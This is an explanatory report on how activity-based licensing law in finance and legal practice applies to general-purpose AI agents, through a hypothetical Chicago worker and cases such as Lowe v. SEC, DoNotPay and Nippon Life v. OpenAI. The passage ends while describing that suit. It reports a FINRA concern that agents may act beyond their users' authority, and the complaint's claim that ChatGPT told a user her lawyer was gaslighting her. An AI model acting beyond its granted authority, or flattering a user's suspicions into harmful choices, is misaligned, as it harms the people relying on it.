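# Activity-based regulation of general-purpose AI agents

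## What do activity-based, entity-based and model-level regulation mean?

Activity-based regulation applies to whoever performs a given activity, by whatever means. Most law on investment advice, securities trading, legal work and medical care takes this form. Anyone who wants to do the work as a business needs a licence and answers to that field's regulator. A general-purpose AI agent, which plans and acts through software tools across many fields, can do several of these kinds of work for one person in one sitting. Lawmakers could keep regulating by activity, and they could also regulate the company behind the agent or the AI model inside it.

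A hypothetical case shows the difficulty. A worker in Chicago who has just lost their job opens a session (one continuous interaction) with one AI agent. The worker asks whether a symptom comes from a prescribed medicine and how to invest $60,000 of retirement savings, tells the agent to place the trades, and has it draft a reply to the former employer's severance offer. Treatment will cost the worker $18,000 once the employer's health insurance ends. Without the agent, the worker would probably have gone to a doctor or pharmacist, an investment adviser, a broker and a lawyer.

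### Activities, perimeters and licences

A regulated activity is something the law lets a person do as a business only with a licence or under special duties. In the UK, for example, section 19 of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* forbids anyone to carry on a regulated activity without an authorisation or an exemption, and a separate order defines the activities. The maximum penalty for a breach is two years in prison and an unlimited fine, according to *PERG 8.23 Regulated activities*, guidance from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises British financial firms. Contracts that an unauthorised business makes in the course of the activity may also be unenforceable, according to the official notes to the Act.

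The perimeter is the legal line between regulated activities and everything else. In the UK, it defines the financial activities for which a firm needs authorisation from the FCA (HM Treasury, 2026). Government and Parliament set the perimeter, not the regulator, and the same product can fall on either side of it. According to the FCA's March 2026 perimeter report, a £20,000 business loan is inside the perimeter if the borrower is a sole trader but outside it if the borrower is a limited company. The perimeter also changes over time. The Treasury's record of a meeting with the FCA gives 15 July 2026 as the date on which "buy now, pay later" credit would come under the FCA. The US has no single statute that sets a perimeter. Instead, federal and state laws separately define which activities are regulated in securities advice, brokerage, legal practice and medicine.

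*Licensing, Market Entry Regulation* (Svorny, 1997) describes how licensing controls both who enters an occupation and how they work afterwards. Applicants must meet set criteria, often training and an exam. Licence holders must keep to the activities their licence permits, and a board can suspend or revoke the licence of someone who does the job badly. Certification and registration are lighter forms of regulation. Under certification, only people with the certificate may use a protected title, but others may still do the work (OECD, *Competition and Regulation in the Professions and Occupations*, 2024). Registration only requires practitioners to enter their names with a regulator. Even so, the share of American jobs under state licensing laws rose from less than 5% in the early 1950s to about 25% by the early 2010s.

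The main reason for requiring a licence is that the customer cannot judge the work. Economists call such services credence goods, because the average buyer can't assess their quality before or after buying them. A patient may recover despite bad advice, or stay ill after good advice. Sellers who know this can offer poor work at the average price, and the OECD notes that the market for good work may eventually fail. *Death By A Thousand Haircuts* (Ohlhausen, 2017), a speech by the then acting chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, contrasts health care with hairdressing. A bad haircut is obvious to the customer and the damage soon passes, but a patient may run serious risks without being able to tell good care from bad. The Chicago worker is in the patient's position. If the agent wrongly blames the medicine and the worker stops taking it, the error may come to light only after the harm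 is irreversible.

Poor work can also hurt people who never bought it. A careless audit may satisfy the company that paid for it but mislead its lenders and investors. A patient who wants only relief from symptoms may go on infecting others.

Many economists doubt that licences achieve all this. Svorny finds that customers' ignorance alone does not justify barring unlicensed people from the work, because certification would already tell customers who is qualified. The stronger arguments for a ban are that it prevents harm to third parties, protects people who cannot look after their own interests, and gives licence holders an incentive to behave well. The OECD found no strong evidence that regulation raises quality, though it adds that quality is hard to measure. Cox and Foster, in a 1990 report for the Federal Trade Commission, concluded that licensing frequently raises prices, but not that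 its costs always exceed its benefits. Professional associations also lobby for licences that keep competitors out, and *The Origins and Evolution of Occupational Licensing in the United States* (Carollo, Hicks and colleagues, 2025) models American licensing as the product of both this lobbying and concern for public welfare. A licence requirement therefore doesn't prove that an activity is dangerous. The arguments about hidden quality and lasting harm are strongest in fields like medicine.

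### Three triggers

A trigger is the fact that makes a set of rules apply. The three approaches differ first of all in their triggers.

Activity-based regulation applies rules according to what a person or firm does. For example, anyone who recommends particular investments to customers as a business needs authorisation, whether they work alone, for a bank or for a software company. If each activity also has its own regulator, regardless of who performs it, the arrangement is called functional regulation.

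Entity-based regulation applies to companies based on characteristics such as their size, spending or type. Bank supervisors, for example, look at the whole bank, and the minimum capital requirement compares a bank's own funds with the riskiness of all its assets, so it covers borrowing and lending together. IMF (2014) describes the difference using a grid with activities along one side and types of firm along the other. An activity-based rule covers one activity across every type of firm, and an entity-based rule covers one type of firm across all its activities.

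Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) offer sample wording for a statute in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. It would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. The figure is illustrative, and they note that a statute could instead count only spending on computing power.

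Model-level regulation applies when an AI model has a particular property. Legislators have mostly chosen training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. California's bill SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. A later amendment limited this to models whose training compute cost at least $100 million. The EU AI Act also uses a compute threshold for some of its rules on general-purpose models. Nobody has shown that models above any such threshold are especially dangerous. Supporters of SB 1047 mostly defended its threshold as a rough way to identify the generation of models after GPT-4.

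The trigger that determines when a rule applies is separate from the rule's content, meaning what it requires. SB 1047 had a model trigger, but its duties fell on the developer, which would have had to submit a safety plan and take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or damage above $500 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a statute that could cover any developer that has trained at least one model with 10^26 operations and then regulate the whole company, including its internal governance and its defences against sabotage by its own staff. Conversely, a rule triggered by a company's spending could impose a duty about individual models, such as keeping a public, up-to-date document on how each released model should behave.

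Writers on finance often classify rules by their content rather than their trigger. *Entity-based vs activity-based regulation* (Borio, Claessens and Tarashev, 2022) treats a cap on mortgages relative to the value of the home as activity-based because it constrains only lending, even if in practice only banks have to obey it. A cap that applies only to banks is entity-based when classified by trigger. Much of the disagreement over which label fits a rule comes from this difference.

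Activity-based rules also differ from use-based AI rules, which apply when an AI system serves a particular purpose, such as hiring. Ball and Ramakrishnan's example of a use-based rule is the Texas bill HB 1709, which legislators seriously considered until March 2025. It would have required developers, distributors and business users of AI to write risk management plans and impact assessments wherever a system's decisions could materially affect a consumer's access to services such as banking or opportunities such as jobs. A bank that used AI to decide on loans would have owed these documents, but a bank whose staff decided by hand would not. Licensing law treats both banks the same, because it depends only on whether someone carried on the regulated activity. The two kinds of rule can cover the same conduct, as when a licensed lender uses AI to decide on a loan.

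The table applies each trigger to the Chicago case.

| Approach | Trigger | Fact that decides whether the rules apply |
|---|---|---|
| Activity-based regulation | What someone does | Whether the answer about the $60,000 counts as investment advice |
| Entity-based regulation | What the company is | Whether the agent's developer spent more than the threshold on AI research |
| Model-level regulation | What the model is | Whether training the agent's model took more than the threshold number of operations |
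| Use-based AI rules | The purpose the AI system serves | Whether, say, the former employer used AI to choose whom to lay off |

The second and third facts are settled before the worker types a word. The first depends on what happens in the session.

### From the developer to the user

Several companies may stand between a model and the person who relies on it. The developer trains the model. The operator offers the agent to users and may also be the developer, as OpenAI is for ChatGPT. A licensed firm is a company or professional, such as a broker, authorised to carry out a regulated activity. The user gives the agent instructions.

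Sources use different names for the parties involved. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) calls the company that adapts a model for a particular use the deployer, and by "user" it mainly means a regulated firm, such as a bank. The next party in the chain is the recipient, who is affected by the AI's action but had no part in producing it. The EU AI Act calls the developer the provider, and uses "deployer" for the party that Reed and colleagues call the user. The parties also know different things, since developers know the weaknesses of their models but not how people will use them, while users know their own purposes but may be unaware of the weaknesses.

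American stockbroking already has a chain of this kind. Robinhood (2026), an online broker, announced in May that customers could connect an outside company's AI agent to a dedicated account, which they fund separately, and let it place orders. According to Robinhood's product page, *Put institutional power to work*, customers review each trade before it goes through unless they change the default setting. By early July customers had opened more than 70,000 of these accounts, a small number compared with Robinhood's 27.7 million customers. The Information reported that those using the accounts were largely experimenting.

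The trades are the only one of the Chicago worker's four requests that the agent can't carry out without a licensed firm, because a retail investor's order reaches the market through a broker. The agent can answer the question about the medicine, suggest a portfolio and write the letter without involving a doctor, adviser or lawyer.

### What makes an agent general

Reed and colleagues name three features that separate an agent from a system that only generates text. The user sets the goal, but the agent works out how to reach it and adjusts its approach as new information arrives. It can use software tools and other AI systems. It also acts directly on outside systems, for instance by making a payment. When the worker says "invest this", the agent may choose the funds, the order size and the timing.

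An agent's tools determine how far it can act. Robinhood connects outside agents through MCP, a common standard for linking AI systems to other services. When Robinhood launched this feature, ChatGPT had no such link to trading, so it could analyse a user's financial data but not buy shares, according to The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases*.

An agent is general when one model with many tools has no fixed purpose. The operator of an app that only recommends portfolios can find out before launch which licence the app requires. A general agent may use the same model to help with medical symptoms, savings and severance letters. The user's request determines which activity it performs next, and the operator may not have anticipated any of them.

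Whether an AI system has a fixed purpose already affects whether British financial regulation covers it. The FCA treats general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT and Claude as outside its regulatory perimeter, even when consumers ask them for help with financial decisions. It thinks a system that a firm deploys specifically to give financial advice would probably fall inside.

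## When does an agent's help with money become a regulated financial activity?

The Chicago worker wants the agent to recommend how to invest the $60,000 and then make the trades. American and British law treat recommending and trading as separate activities, each with its own test and exceptions, so the company behind an agent could need a licence for one and not the other.

### Recommending investments in the US

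The *Investment Advisers Act of 1940* requires investment advisers to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator, or with a state. Under the Act, an adviser is in the business of advising others about securities for compensation. The Act doesn't cover someone who gives friends free stock tips.

SEC staff interpreted the definition broadly in a 1987 release. Any economic benefit counts as compensation, including a single fee that covers many services or a payment from a third party. A monthly subscription to a general agent could therefore count, even if most subscribers never ask about money. Advice doesn't have to be the main thing a company sells. A company is in the business of giving advice if it gives specific investment advice on more than rare, isolated occasions. Staff treat a suggested split between types of fund as specific, so an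 agent that tells the worker to put 60% into stock index funds and 40% into bond funds is giving specific advice, even though it has named no fund.

Whether software or a person gives the advice makes no difference. In 2017, SEC staff issued guidance for robo-advisers, which build and manage portfolios automatically from a customer's answers to a questionnaire. The staff assumed that the companies running these services were registered advisers with a fiduciary duty to act in the client's interest. On a plain reading, a company whose general-purpose agent regularly recommends portfolios to paying users looks like an investment adviser too.

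Its most obvious defence is the Act's exclusion for publishers, which covers genuine newspapers, news magazines and financial publications of general and regular circulation. The Supreme Court decided the scope of this exclusion in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985). The SEC had revoked Christopher Lowe's registration after criminal convictions, including one for misappropriating a client's money, and sued to stop him when he kept selling investment newsletters by subscription. The trial judge allowed the newsletters and barred Lowe only from advising subscribers by telephone, by individual letter or in person. An appeals court sided with the SEC, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision.

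Five of the eight justices who took part relied on the exclusion. They concluded that Congress wanted to regulate personal advice, and that a publisher stays outside the Act if its advice is impersonal, disinterested and published regularly rather than whenever the market moves. The other three justices thought the Act did cover Lowe but that stopping the newsletters violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. They too drew a line at personal dealing, reasoning that the government may license professions and that someone who takes charge of a client's affairs and exercises judgement in light of that client's needs is practising one.

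The operator of a general agent could argue that it resembles Lowe, because it offers the same service to everyone and no human adviser forms a relationship with the user. But the agent writes each reply on request, to answer one user's question, which is closer to the individual letters and telephone calls that the trial judge forbade. The publisher's defence looks plausible for an agent that explains how index funds work, but weak for one that recommends a portfolio based on the worker's savings, job loss and medical bills.

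### Recommending investments in the UK

British law has more categories between plain information and advice. The table shows how the answer about the savings might change category if the worker were in London.

| What the agent tells the worker | Category | Does the company need authorisation? |
|---|---|---|
| What an index fund is and what it charges | Information | No |
| Money needed within a year usually belongs in cash, not shares | Guidance | No |
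| A fund suggested to everyone who shares a few broad characteristics, such as age and amount of cash | Targeted support | Yes, with a specific permission |
| Put this much of your savings into this named fund | Advice | Yes |

Targeted support, a new category in force since April 2026, lets licensed firms make pension and investment recommendations designed for groups of consumers with common characteristics, without the cost of full individual advice. *Agentic AI for Scaling Targeted Support* (Cummins, Bowden and colleagues, 2026) proposes a governance framework for firms that want AI agents to deliver it on a large scale.

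In the UK, advice on investments is regulated only if it concerns a particular investment. Advice to use the 60/40 split between types of fund, which SEC staff would treat as specific, is therefore usually generic and needs no authorisation. If the agent names a fund and comments on the merits of buying it, the advice can be regulated.

The test is also stricter for a company with no licence. For most firms that the FCA has already authorised, advice on investments means a personal recommendation, which is one that the firm presents as suitable for the customer or bases on the customer's circumstances. A recommendation issued only to the public at large doesn't count. For an unauthorised company, an older and broader test covers any advice on the merits of buying or selling a particular investment, whether personal or not. Newspapers and regularly updated information services have an exception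 much like the American one, unless their main purpose is to give investment advice or to get people to trade.

### Remembered context

Both countries, then, give weight to whether advice is personal. This is hard to judge for general agents because a language model generates each reply from all the text it has been given, including the latest question, earlier messages in the session and, in products with a memory feature, facts saved from previous conversations. Customers reveal their circumstances while asking about other things, so nobody has to design a questionnaire to collect this information.

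Suppose the worker asks only how to invest $60,000 of retirement savings. With no other information, an agent might suggest low-cost, diversified funds, as a newspaper column might. But the worker has already mentioned the job loss and the $18,000 treatment, so a sensible agent would suggest keeping $18,000 in cash and investing at most $42,000. That answer is based on the worker's personal circumstances, even if it ends with a disclaimer that it isn't financial advice.

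Other cases are harder to detect. An agent might recommend a cautious fund because of the user's medical bills without saying so, in the same words as a generic answer. A regulator would need to see the whole session, and anything the agent had stored, to tell the two apart. An agent may also tell a user that a fund is right "for you" without having used any personal facts, and presenting a recommendation as suitable is enough to meet the British test.

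The same facts also make the advice better. If the worker puts all $60,000 into shares and the market falls just before the hospital bill arrives, selling shares to pay the bill makes the loss permanent. An operator could stay further from the legal line by making its agent ignore what users have told it, but the worker would get worse advice. This is the main problem with using personalisation as the test, and a disclaimer doesn't remove it.

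### Placing the trades

In the US, anyone in the business of carrying out securities transactions for other people's accounts must register as a broker under the *Securities Exchange Act of 1934*. Most brokers that serve the public must also join the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry's self-regulatory body. To decide who is a broker, courts consider facts such as whether a company earns a commission on each trade, holds customers' money, finds customers for particular investments or advises on the merits of those investments.

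In 2024, a federal judge in New York held that the crypto company Coinbase did not act as a broker by offering Coinbase Wallet, which let users compare prices and send their own trades to outside exchanges. Coinbase charged a fee, but users kept control of their assets and decisions, and the software only supplied the technical means to trade. An agent that only passes the worker's order to a broker resembles the wallet, while one that picks the funds, sizes the orders and chooses when to buy does much more. A fee per trade would strengthen the case for registration.

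On 13 April 2026, SEC staff issued a statement on whether providers of certain interfaces that prepare trades in crypto securities must register as brokers. SIFMA, the securities industry's trade association, welcomed the attempt at clarity in its comment letter, *Staff Statement Regarding Broker-Dealer Registration of CUIs* (2026), but raised questions about the process and substance. The SEC staff statement concerns crypto interfaces, so it does not address agents that trade ordinary shares.

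Agents have begun to trade. According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, an outside agent connected to a customer's dedicated Robinhood account can look up the portfolio's value, buying power and account information, and can place the available types of order. InvestmentNews' *Robinhood just made a bold move into AI-powered trading* (2026) reported that customers can let the agent trade shares without approving each transaction. Robinhood also plans to let agents research and trade continuously or on a schedule. Public, another American investment platform, also lets customers connect their own agents. Connecting an agent to an account so that it can trade therefore also gives it more personal information on which to base a recommendation.

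In September Robinhood began offering its own agents. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) reports that users can choose between models from OpenAI and Anthropic. When Robinhood supplies the agent, a licensed broker is responsible for both the recommendation and the trade, and American brokers who recommend securities to ordinary customers must act in those customers' best interest. When the customer brings an outside agent, Robinhood can more easily argue that the order is the customer's own decision. In that case, the outside company may have given the only recommendation, perhaps without a licence.

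The UK treats several kinds of help with investments as separate regulated activities. They include buying or selling investments as someone's agent and arranging deals for others. Managing someone's investments is also regulated if it involves discretion, so an agent left to run a worker's portfolio could fall into this category even if a licensed broker executed every order.

There are exceptions for people who deal or arrange through an authorised firm, but these are limited. One version applies only if the customer clearly hasn't sought advice from the intermediary about the merits of the deal, or if the intermediary refused to give it and recommended an authorised adviser instead. A customer who only asked an agent to buy a named fund through a broker might satisfy this condition. But an earlier request in the same session can change the legal status of a trade. If the Chicago worker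 were in London, the exception would not apply, because the worker asked the same agent what to buy a minute before asking it to make the purchase.

### What American regulators have said about agents

American regulators have mostly repeated that existing rules apply. According to *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), a summary by the law firm Debevoise, FINRA's annual report discussed the risks of AI agents for the first time. FINRA described its rules as technology-neutral and kept firms responsible for compliance when they use AI. The law firm Snell & Wilmer goes further in *FINRA's 2026 Oversight Report Signals a Supervisory Reckoning for Autonomous AI* (2025), interpreting the report to mean that a broker's duties to supervise and keep records change materially once an AI system can act and not just write.

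On 27 January 2026 FINRA published *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, which describes how its members use agents. The types it covers include trade execution agents, which analyse markets, generate strategies and place trades with varying human oversight. The risks it identifies include that an agent may act beyond the scope and authority its user intended, according to Orrick's *FINRA publishes agentic AI overview within financial services* (2026). FINRA (2026) states that the publication creates no new requirements and no new interpretations of existing ones. The rules it refers to bind member firms. An AI company that isn't a broker is not a member, so FINRA's reminders don't settle whether that company should have registered.

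The SEC has moved away from AI-specific rules. In June 2025 it withdrew a 2023 proposal on conflicts of interest that would have covered brokers and advisers who use predictive technology with investors. In *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*, SEC chairman Paul Atkins cites as a model the agency's move in the late 1990s from case-by-case letters to a more flexible approach to electronic trading. That flexibility would help a company that knows it is regulated and wants room to experiment, but it doesn't settle whether the operator of a general agent is regulated.

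Representatives Bill Foster and Brad Sherman (2026) led a letter to SEC Chairman Atkins on 23 June requesting the agency's views on brokerage and investment advice provided through AI agents. Eight Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee signed it, according to Orrick's *Democratic lawmakers press SEC on broker-dealer and AI developer responsibilities* (2026). The signatories also asked whether current securities laws are sufficient and what legal responsibilities brokers, AI developers and even the agents themselves have (Office of Rep. Bill Foster, *Foster, Sherman Seek Regulatory Clarity on Agentic AI Trading*, 2026).

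The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates futures and other derivatives, so its rules would matter to the worker only if the agent traded those. In December 2024, CFTC staff reminded registered firms that their existing duties apply when they use AI. The CFTC's rules for trading advisers also depend on whether the advice is personal. Someone who neither directs clients' accounts nor tailors advice to their circumstances doesn't have to register.

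### The dispute over general-purpose AI in Britain

The FCA has taken a clearer position than the SEC, though a contested one. It holds that people who use general-purpose AI models are not receiving regulated financial advice. It reasons from the system's purpose, arguing that a company that offers a model for general use has not set up as an adviser just because users ask it about their pensions.

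Gareth Fatchett of FS Legal Solicitors disputes this in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?* (2026). Fatchett notes that the FCA accepts that consumers increasingly use these systems to make investment decisions, and warns that the answers may be misleading, inaccurate or out of date. To test the position, Fatchett and colleagues asked a selection of widely available models for discrete financial advice. Fatchett concedes that there are legal complications.

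Under the business test, a company needs authorisation only if it carries on the activity "by way of business", which *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) explains as continuously and for commercial purposes. Experiments like Fatchett's can show that a model names funds and weighs a user's circumstances, but not that the company behind it gives advice by way of business. Even so, the FCA's view is hard to apply to a company that answers money questions every day for paying subscribers. That looks continuous and commercial, even if money is a small part of what the subscribers ask about. SEC staff, by contrast, don't require advice to be a company's main business.

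Either answer would cause problems. If Fatchett is right, large AI companies may be committing an offence each day, and their simplest way to stop would be to make their models refuse questions about particular investments. Only about 9% of British consumers receive traditional regulated advice, so many would lose the only tailored help they have. If the FCA is right, a licensed adviser and a chatbot can give the same recommendation, but only the adviser has to ensure that it suits the customer. Regulated firms complained to Mills that they could not offer personalised support that unregulated AI platforms already give.

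### The Mills Review

The FCA's board asked Sheldon Mills, then one of its senior officials, to examine how AI would change retail financial services by 2030 and beyond. Mills concluded that the FCA should not rush to write rules and that the activity-based foundation of regulation remained broadly sound. PYMNTS's *FCA Seeks More AI Regulation as Agents Take Over Finance* (6 July 2026) nevertheless presented his findings as a call for tougher rules.

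The Mills review instead found the problem in influence that no regulated activity covers. It sorts AI use into five levels by the human's role: operating a tool, collaborating with it, consulting it for recommendations, approving the actions it prepares, and observing while it acts within limits. The regulatory perimeter works well at the first level. Difficulties begin at the second, where AI compares and ranks options, and grow at the third, where personalised recommendations resemble regulated advice but may fall outside the rules. At the fifth, the perimeter may no longer capture the companies with the most influence over what consumers do. The Chicago worker's question about the $60,000 belongs at the third level, and the trades belong at the fourth or fifth, depending on whether the worker approves each one. The review judged that the rules on senior managers' accountability work effectively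 up to the third level.

The way an AI company earns money could make it even harder to tell whether its agent's help is a regulated activity. The company might sell subscriptions, take referral fees or accept payment for showing one product above another. It could then build something that works like a regulated distribution business before any regulator responded.

In April 2026, Yonder Consulting surveyed 5,026 British adults with bank accounts online for Mills. Among the 92% who had carried out at least one personal finance task, 16% used AI to help. The figure was 20% among people reviewing their investments and 7% among those dealing with bills. People mostly asked AI to explain or compare, and few delegated decisions to it. Of those who used AI for finance, 24% had uploaded personal data or documents. Of all adults surveyed, 13% would let an AI tool see their financial information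 in real time.

The survey also asked people whether they would use three hypothetical AI products. Of all respondents, 36% said they would use one that reviews their accounts and makes recommendations, 30% one that acts after asking permission each time, and 20% one that acts alone within goals they have set. Because the products were hypothetical, these answers are weak evidence of what people will do. More usefully, the survey found that only 40% knew they would have no formal route to compensation if financial advice from a general-purpose AI service went wrong. The rest either didn't know or believed that some protection existed.

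Mills's most urgent recommendation was a review, to finish within three to six months, of general-purpose models outside the regulatory perimeter. It would examine how the line between guidance and advice works in conversation, how the business test applies to general-purpose tools, and how the rules on arranging and financial promotions apply to a single continuous AI-led interaction. The FCA would then amend its guidance, ask the government to move the perimeter, or change nothing.

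For the longer term, Mills suggested new powers that stop short of requiring a full licence. The Designated Activities Regime lets the Treasury bring a specific activity under FCA rules without requiring everyone who performs it to be authorised. Mills wants the FCA to have direct powers under that regime and under the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*, which the competition authority can already use. Mills also proposed wider FCA powers over technology suppliers on which many financial firms depend. The FCA and, for new powers, the government will decide whether to adopt these recommendations.

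Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, discussed the boundary in an October speech, *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (2026). She said that four in five less experienced investors under 40 had used AI to help them invest, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA: Boundary between regulated and unregulated AI financial advice becoming blurred* (2026). That is far above the 16% in Mills's survey, which covered everyone with a bank account and a much wider range of tasks. Rusu said the FCA's answer was to clarify the existing boundary, not simply to expand its remit.

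### The FCA's November page on agents

On 24 November 2026 the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out its expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms that want to offer agents. Some products may need authorisation at launch, and others may need it as they develop. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) lists the activities that may require authorisation, including payment services, financial promotions, credit broking and financial advice. Calling a business a technology provider does not exempt it, because Parliament sets the boundary of regulation. The FCA also said it would use its powers against companies that offer regulated services without authorisation.

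An agent's help with money can be a regulated activity even if the agent moves no money, because the FCA's list of regulated activities includes advice. But an agent that carries out a customer's exact instructions through a licensed broker may be unregulated if one of the exceptions applies. Stan (2026), in *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence*, sums up the FCA's message as a line that a company crosses when its agent stops giving information and starts acting. This is a useful warning to companies, but an incomplete account of the law because it omits both cases.

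The FCA acknowledged that personalised context makes the legal questions harder, but its November page sets no test based on that point. The FCA expects AI providers to give clear and consistent disclaimers about the limits of the financial information and advice their models generate, and to support them with practical safeguards. Disclaimers may help the 60% of people who don't know they lack protection, but they wouldn't change whether a reply was based on the customer's circumstances.

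The FCA suggests that consumers approve each transaction or let an agent act only within limits set in advance, and that they check what protection exists if a transaction goes wrong. *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reports that on 30 November the FCA also described good and poor practice for firms and stressed that agents need clear limits. The FCA plans an Agentic Policy Sprint, a working exercise with technology companies, financial firms and policymakers, but has not set a date.

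The page also says companies should reassess their products as they add functions. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) notes that an application that only presents financial information could later gain features that bring it inside the regulatory perimeter. Reassessment is workable when the company decides what to add, but with a general agent, the user may add the function. For example, a user who links an outside agent to a Robinhood account enables it to trade, though the company that built the agent may never have decided to enter that business.

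## When does an agent's drafting become the practice of law?

Finally, the Chicago worker asks the agent to write a reply to the severance offer, requesting another $18,000 to pay for the treatment. Employers usually pay severance in exchange for a release, in which the employee gives up the right to sue over the job or how it ended. Writing this letter could count as practising law, which every US state restricts to people with a law licence. Lawyers call a breach of this rule the unauthorised practice of law.

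### How states define the practice of law

*Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) describes two Illinois statutes. The Attorney Act, from the mid-1800s, bars anyone without a licence from practising law, and a 1917 Act bars corporations from providing legal services to customers. The working definition of legal practice comes from the Illinois Supreme Court, which in 1933 extended it beyond court work to "the preparation of legal instruments of all kinds" and to any advice a client receives about a legal matter. The insurer Nippon Life (2026) quotes this definition in a lawsuit that accuses OpenAI of practising law without a licence. Read literally, the definition would cover an accountant who explains a tax rule.

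States define legal practice differently because each state's highest court controls the legal profession there, and judges and legislators settled the boundaries one dispute at a time. Some states list tasks, while others ask whether the work requires a lawyer's judgement. The Utah Supreme Court defines the practice of law in a court rule. The American Bar Association drafted a model definition in 2002, but the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) warned that it would shut out useful competitors, and the association left each state to write its own. An agent that operates nationwide may therefore break the law in one state by giving an answer that is legal in another.

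The purpose of the rules has also shifted. Kalish notes that many states once let almost anyone appear in court for someone else, and that Indiana's 1851 constitution gave every voter the right to practise law. Early restrictions, such as one the Illinois Supreme Court applied in 1841, were meant to protect people from incompetent representatives. By the late 1800s, lawyers also faced competition from companies that did legal paperwork without them.

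### Forms, software and advice

Courts usually let anyone publish legal information or blank forms, but require a licence to apply the law to one person's facts. Norman Dacey, who was not a lawyer, wrote a book of forms and instructions called *How to Avoid Probate!*. New York's highest court allowed its sale in 1967 because Dacey was addressing the public and had no relationship with any particular reader. The Supreme Court later reasoned in much the same way about investment newsletters in *Lowe v. SEC*.

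Filling in a form for someone else can be the practice of law, depending on the document. In 1966 the Illinois Supreme Court let estate agents add names, prices and similar facts to a standard offer to buy a house, but did not let them prepare the deeds and mortgages that followed.

Document-preparation software raised the same problem before chatbots did. In 1999 a federal judge banned the sale of Quicken Family Lawyer in Texas. The program, from Parsons Technology, interviewed users and adapted legal forms to their answers. The Texas legislature soon exempted software from the licensing rules if it clearly states that it is no substitute for a lawyer's advice, and an appeals court set the ban aside. A disclaimer would not exempt software that gives investment advice from the licensing rules for that activity.

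Missouri customers of LegalZoom, which sells legal documents online, brought a class action arguing that they had paid an unlicensed company to do legal work. In 2011 a federal judge distinguished blank forms, which anyone may sell in Missouri, from LegalZoom's service, in which customers answered a questionnaire and the company produced the finished document. The judge refused to rule for LegalZoom on most of the claims, and the parties settled before trial. North Carolina, after its own dispute with LegalZoom, passed a law in 2016 that lets websites prepare documents if a lawyer licensed in the state has reviewed each template. That solution doesn't suit a general agent, which writes each document from scratch, without templates a lawyer could review.

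### The severance letter, turn by turn

Suppose the worker starts by asking what a general release is. The agent explains that it is a promise to give up legal claims, often including claims the worker doesn't yet know about. A book could contain the same answer, so the agent is only publishing information.

The worker then pastes in the offer and asks what its fourth clause means. The agent replies that by signing, the worker would give up any claim for discrimination or an unpaid bonus. Because the agent is interpreting one person's contract, its reply is advice under the broad Illinois definition, even though a friend who read the page carefully might say the same.

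Next the worker asks whether to sign. Suppose the worker is 52 and the employer wants an answer by Friday. Under federal law, a release of age discrimination claims is valid only if the employer gives a worker aged 40 or over at least 21 days to consider it. A good agent would point this out, ask whether younger colleagues kept their jobs and advise against signing by Friday. It would then clearly be practicing law, because it would have chosen a statute, applied it to the worker's age and recommended what to do, as a lawyer might in a first meeting.

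The letter can be harder to classify than the advice before it. Anyone may write a polite note asking for more money, and if the worker dictates the wording, the agent is only typing. A more useful letter would mention the 21 days, hint at an age discrimination claim and propose new wording for the release. Choosing which claims to raise and redrafting a contract are legal work. The worker types "draft a reply" for either letter, so nobody can tell from the request alone whether the agent will need a licence. If the agent also emails the letter and negotiates with the employer, it is acting for the worker as well as advising.

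A company could tell its agent to stop after explaining the clause. OpenAI instead changed its terms on 29 October 2025 to prohibit using ChatGPT for tailored legal advice, according to Nippon Life's complaint. This resembles the line courts draw, but it puts the duty on users, who are often the least able to recognise when an explanation has become advice. It also doesn't stop the model from answering.

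### The FTC's order against DoNotPay

DoNotPay, an online subscription service, advertised itself as "the world's first robot lawyer". It claimed that its AI could perform legal services, according to the FTC's *DoNotPay, Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024). The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer and had not hired lawyers to check the legal features. The FTC's final order, approved 5–0 in January 2025, required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and notify people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023. It also bars the company from advertising, without evidence, that its service performs like a real lawyer.

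The FTC's case against DoNotPay was about false advertising and did not decide whether the company had practised law. An honest description of the same service would have avoided the charge, so the order gives little guidance on a general agent whose maker says the agent isn't a lawyer. An Illinois law firm, MillerKing, accused DoNotPay of unauthorised practice in 2023, but a federal judge dismissed the suit because the firm had not shown that DoNotPay harmed it.

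### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

Nippon Life has a stronger claim that it was harmed. It sued OpenAI in federal court in Chicago on 4 March 2026, seeking $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, according to *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*. The case was still pending in October.

The dispute began when disability payments stopped for Graciela Dela Torre, who was insured by Nippon Life through her employer. She sued, then settled in January 2024 and gave up all further claims. A year later she asked her lawyer about reopening the case, and he replied that it was closed for good. According to the complaint, she uploaded this reply to ChatGPT and asked whether the lawyer was gaslighting her, and ChatGPT said he was. She dismissed her lawyers and used ChatGPT to draft a motion to reopen the case.

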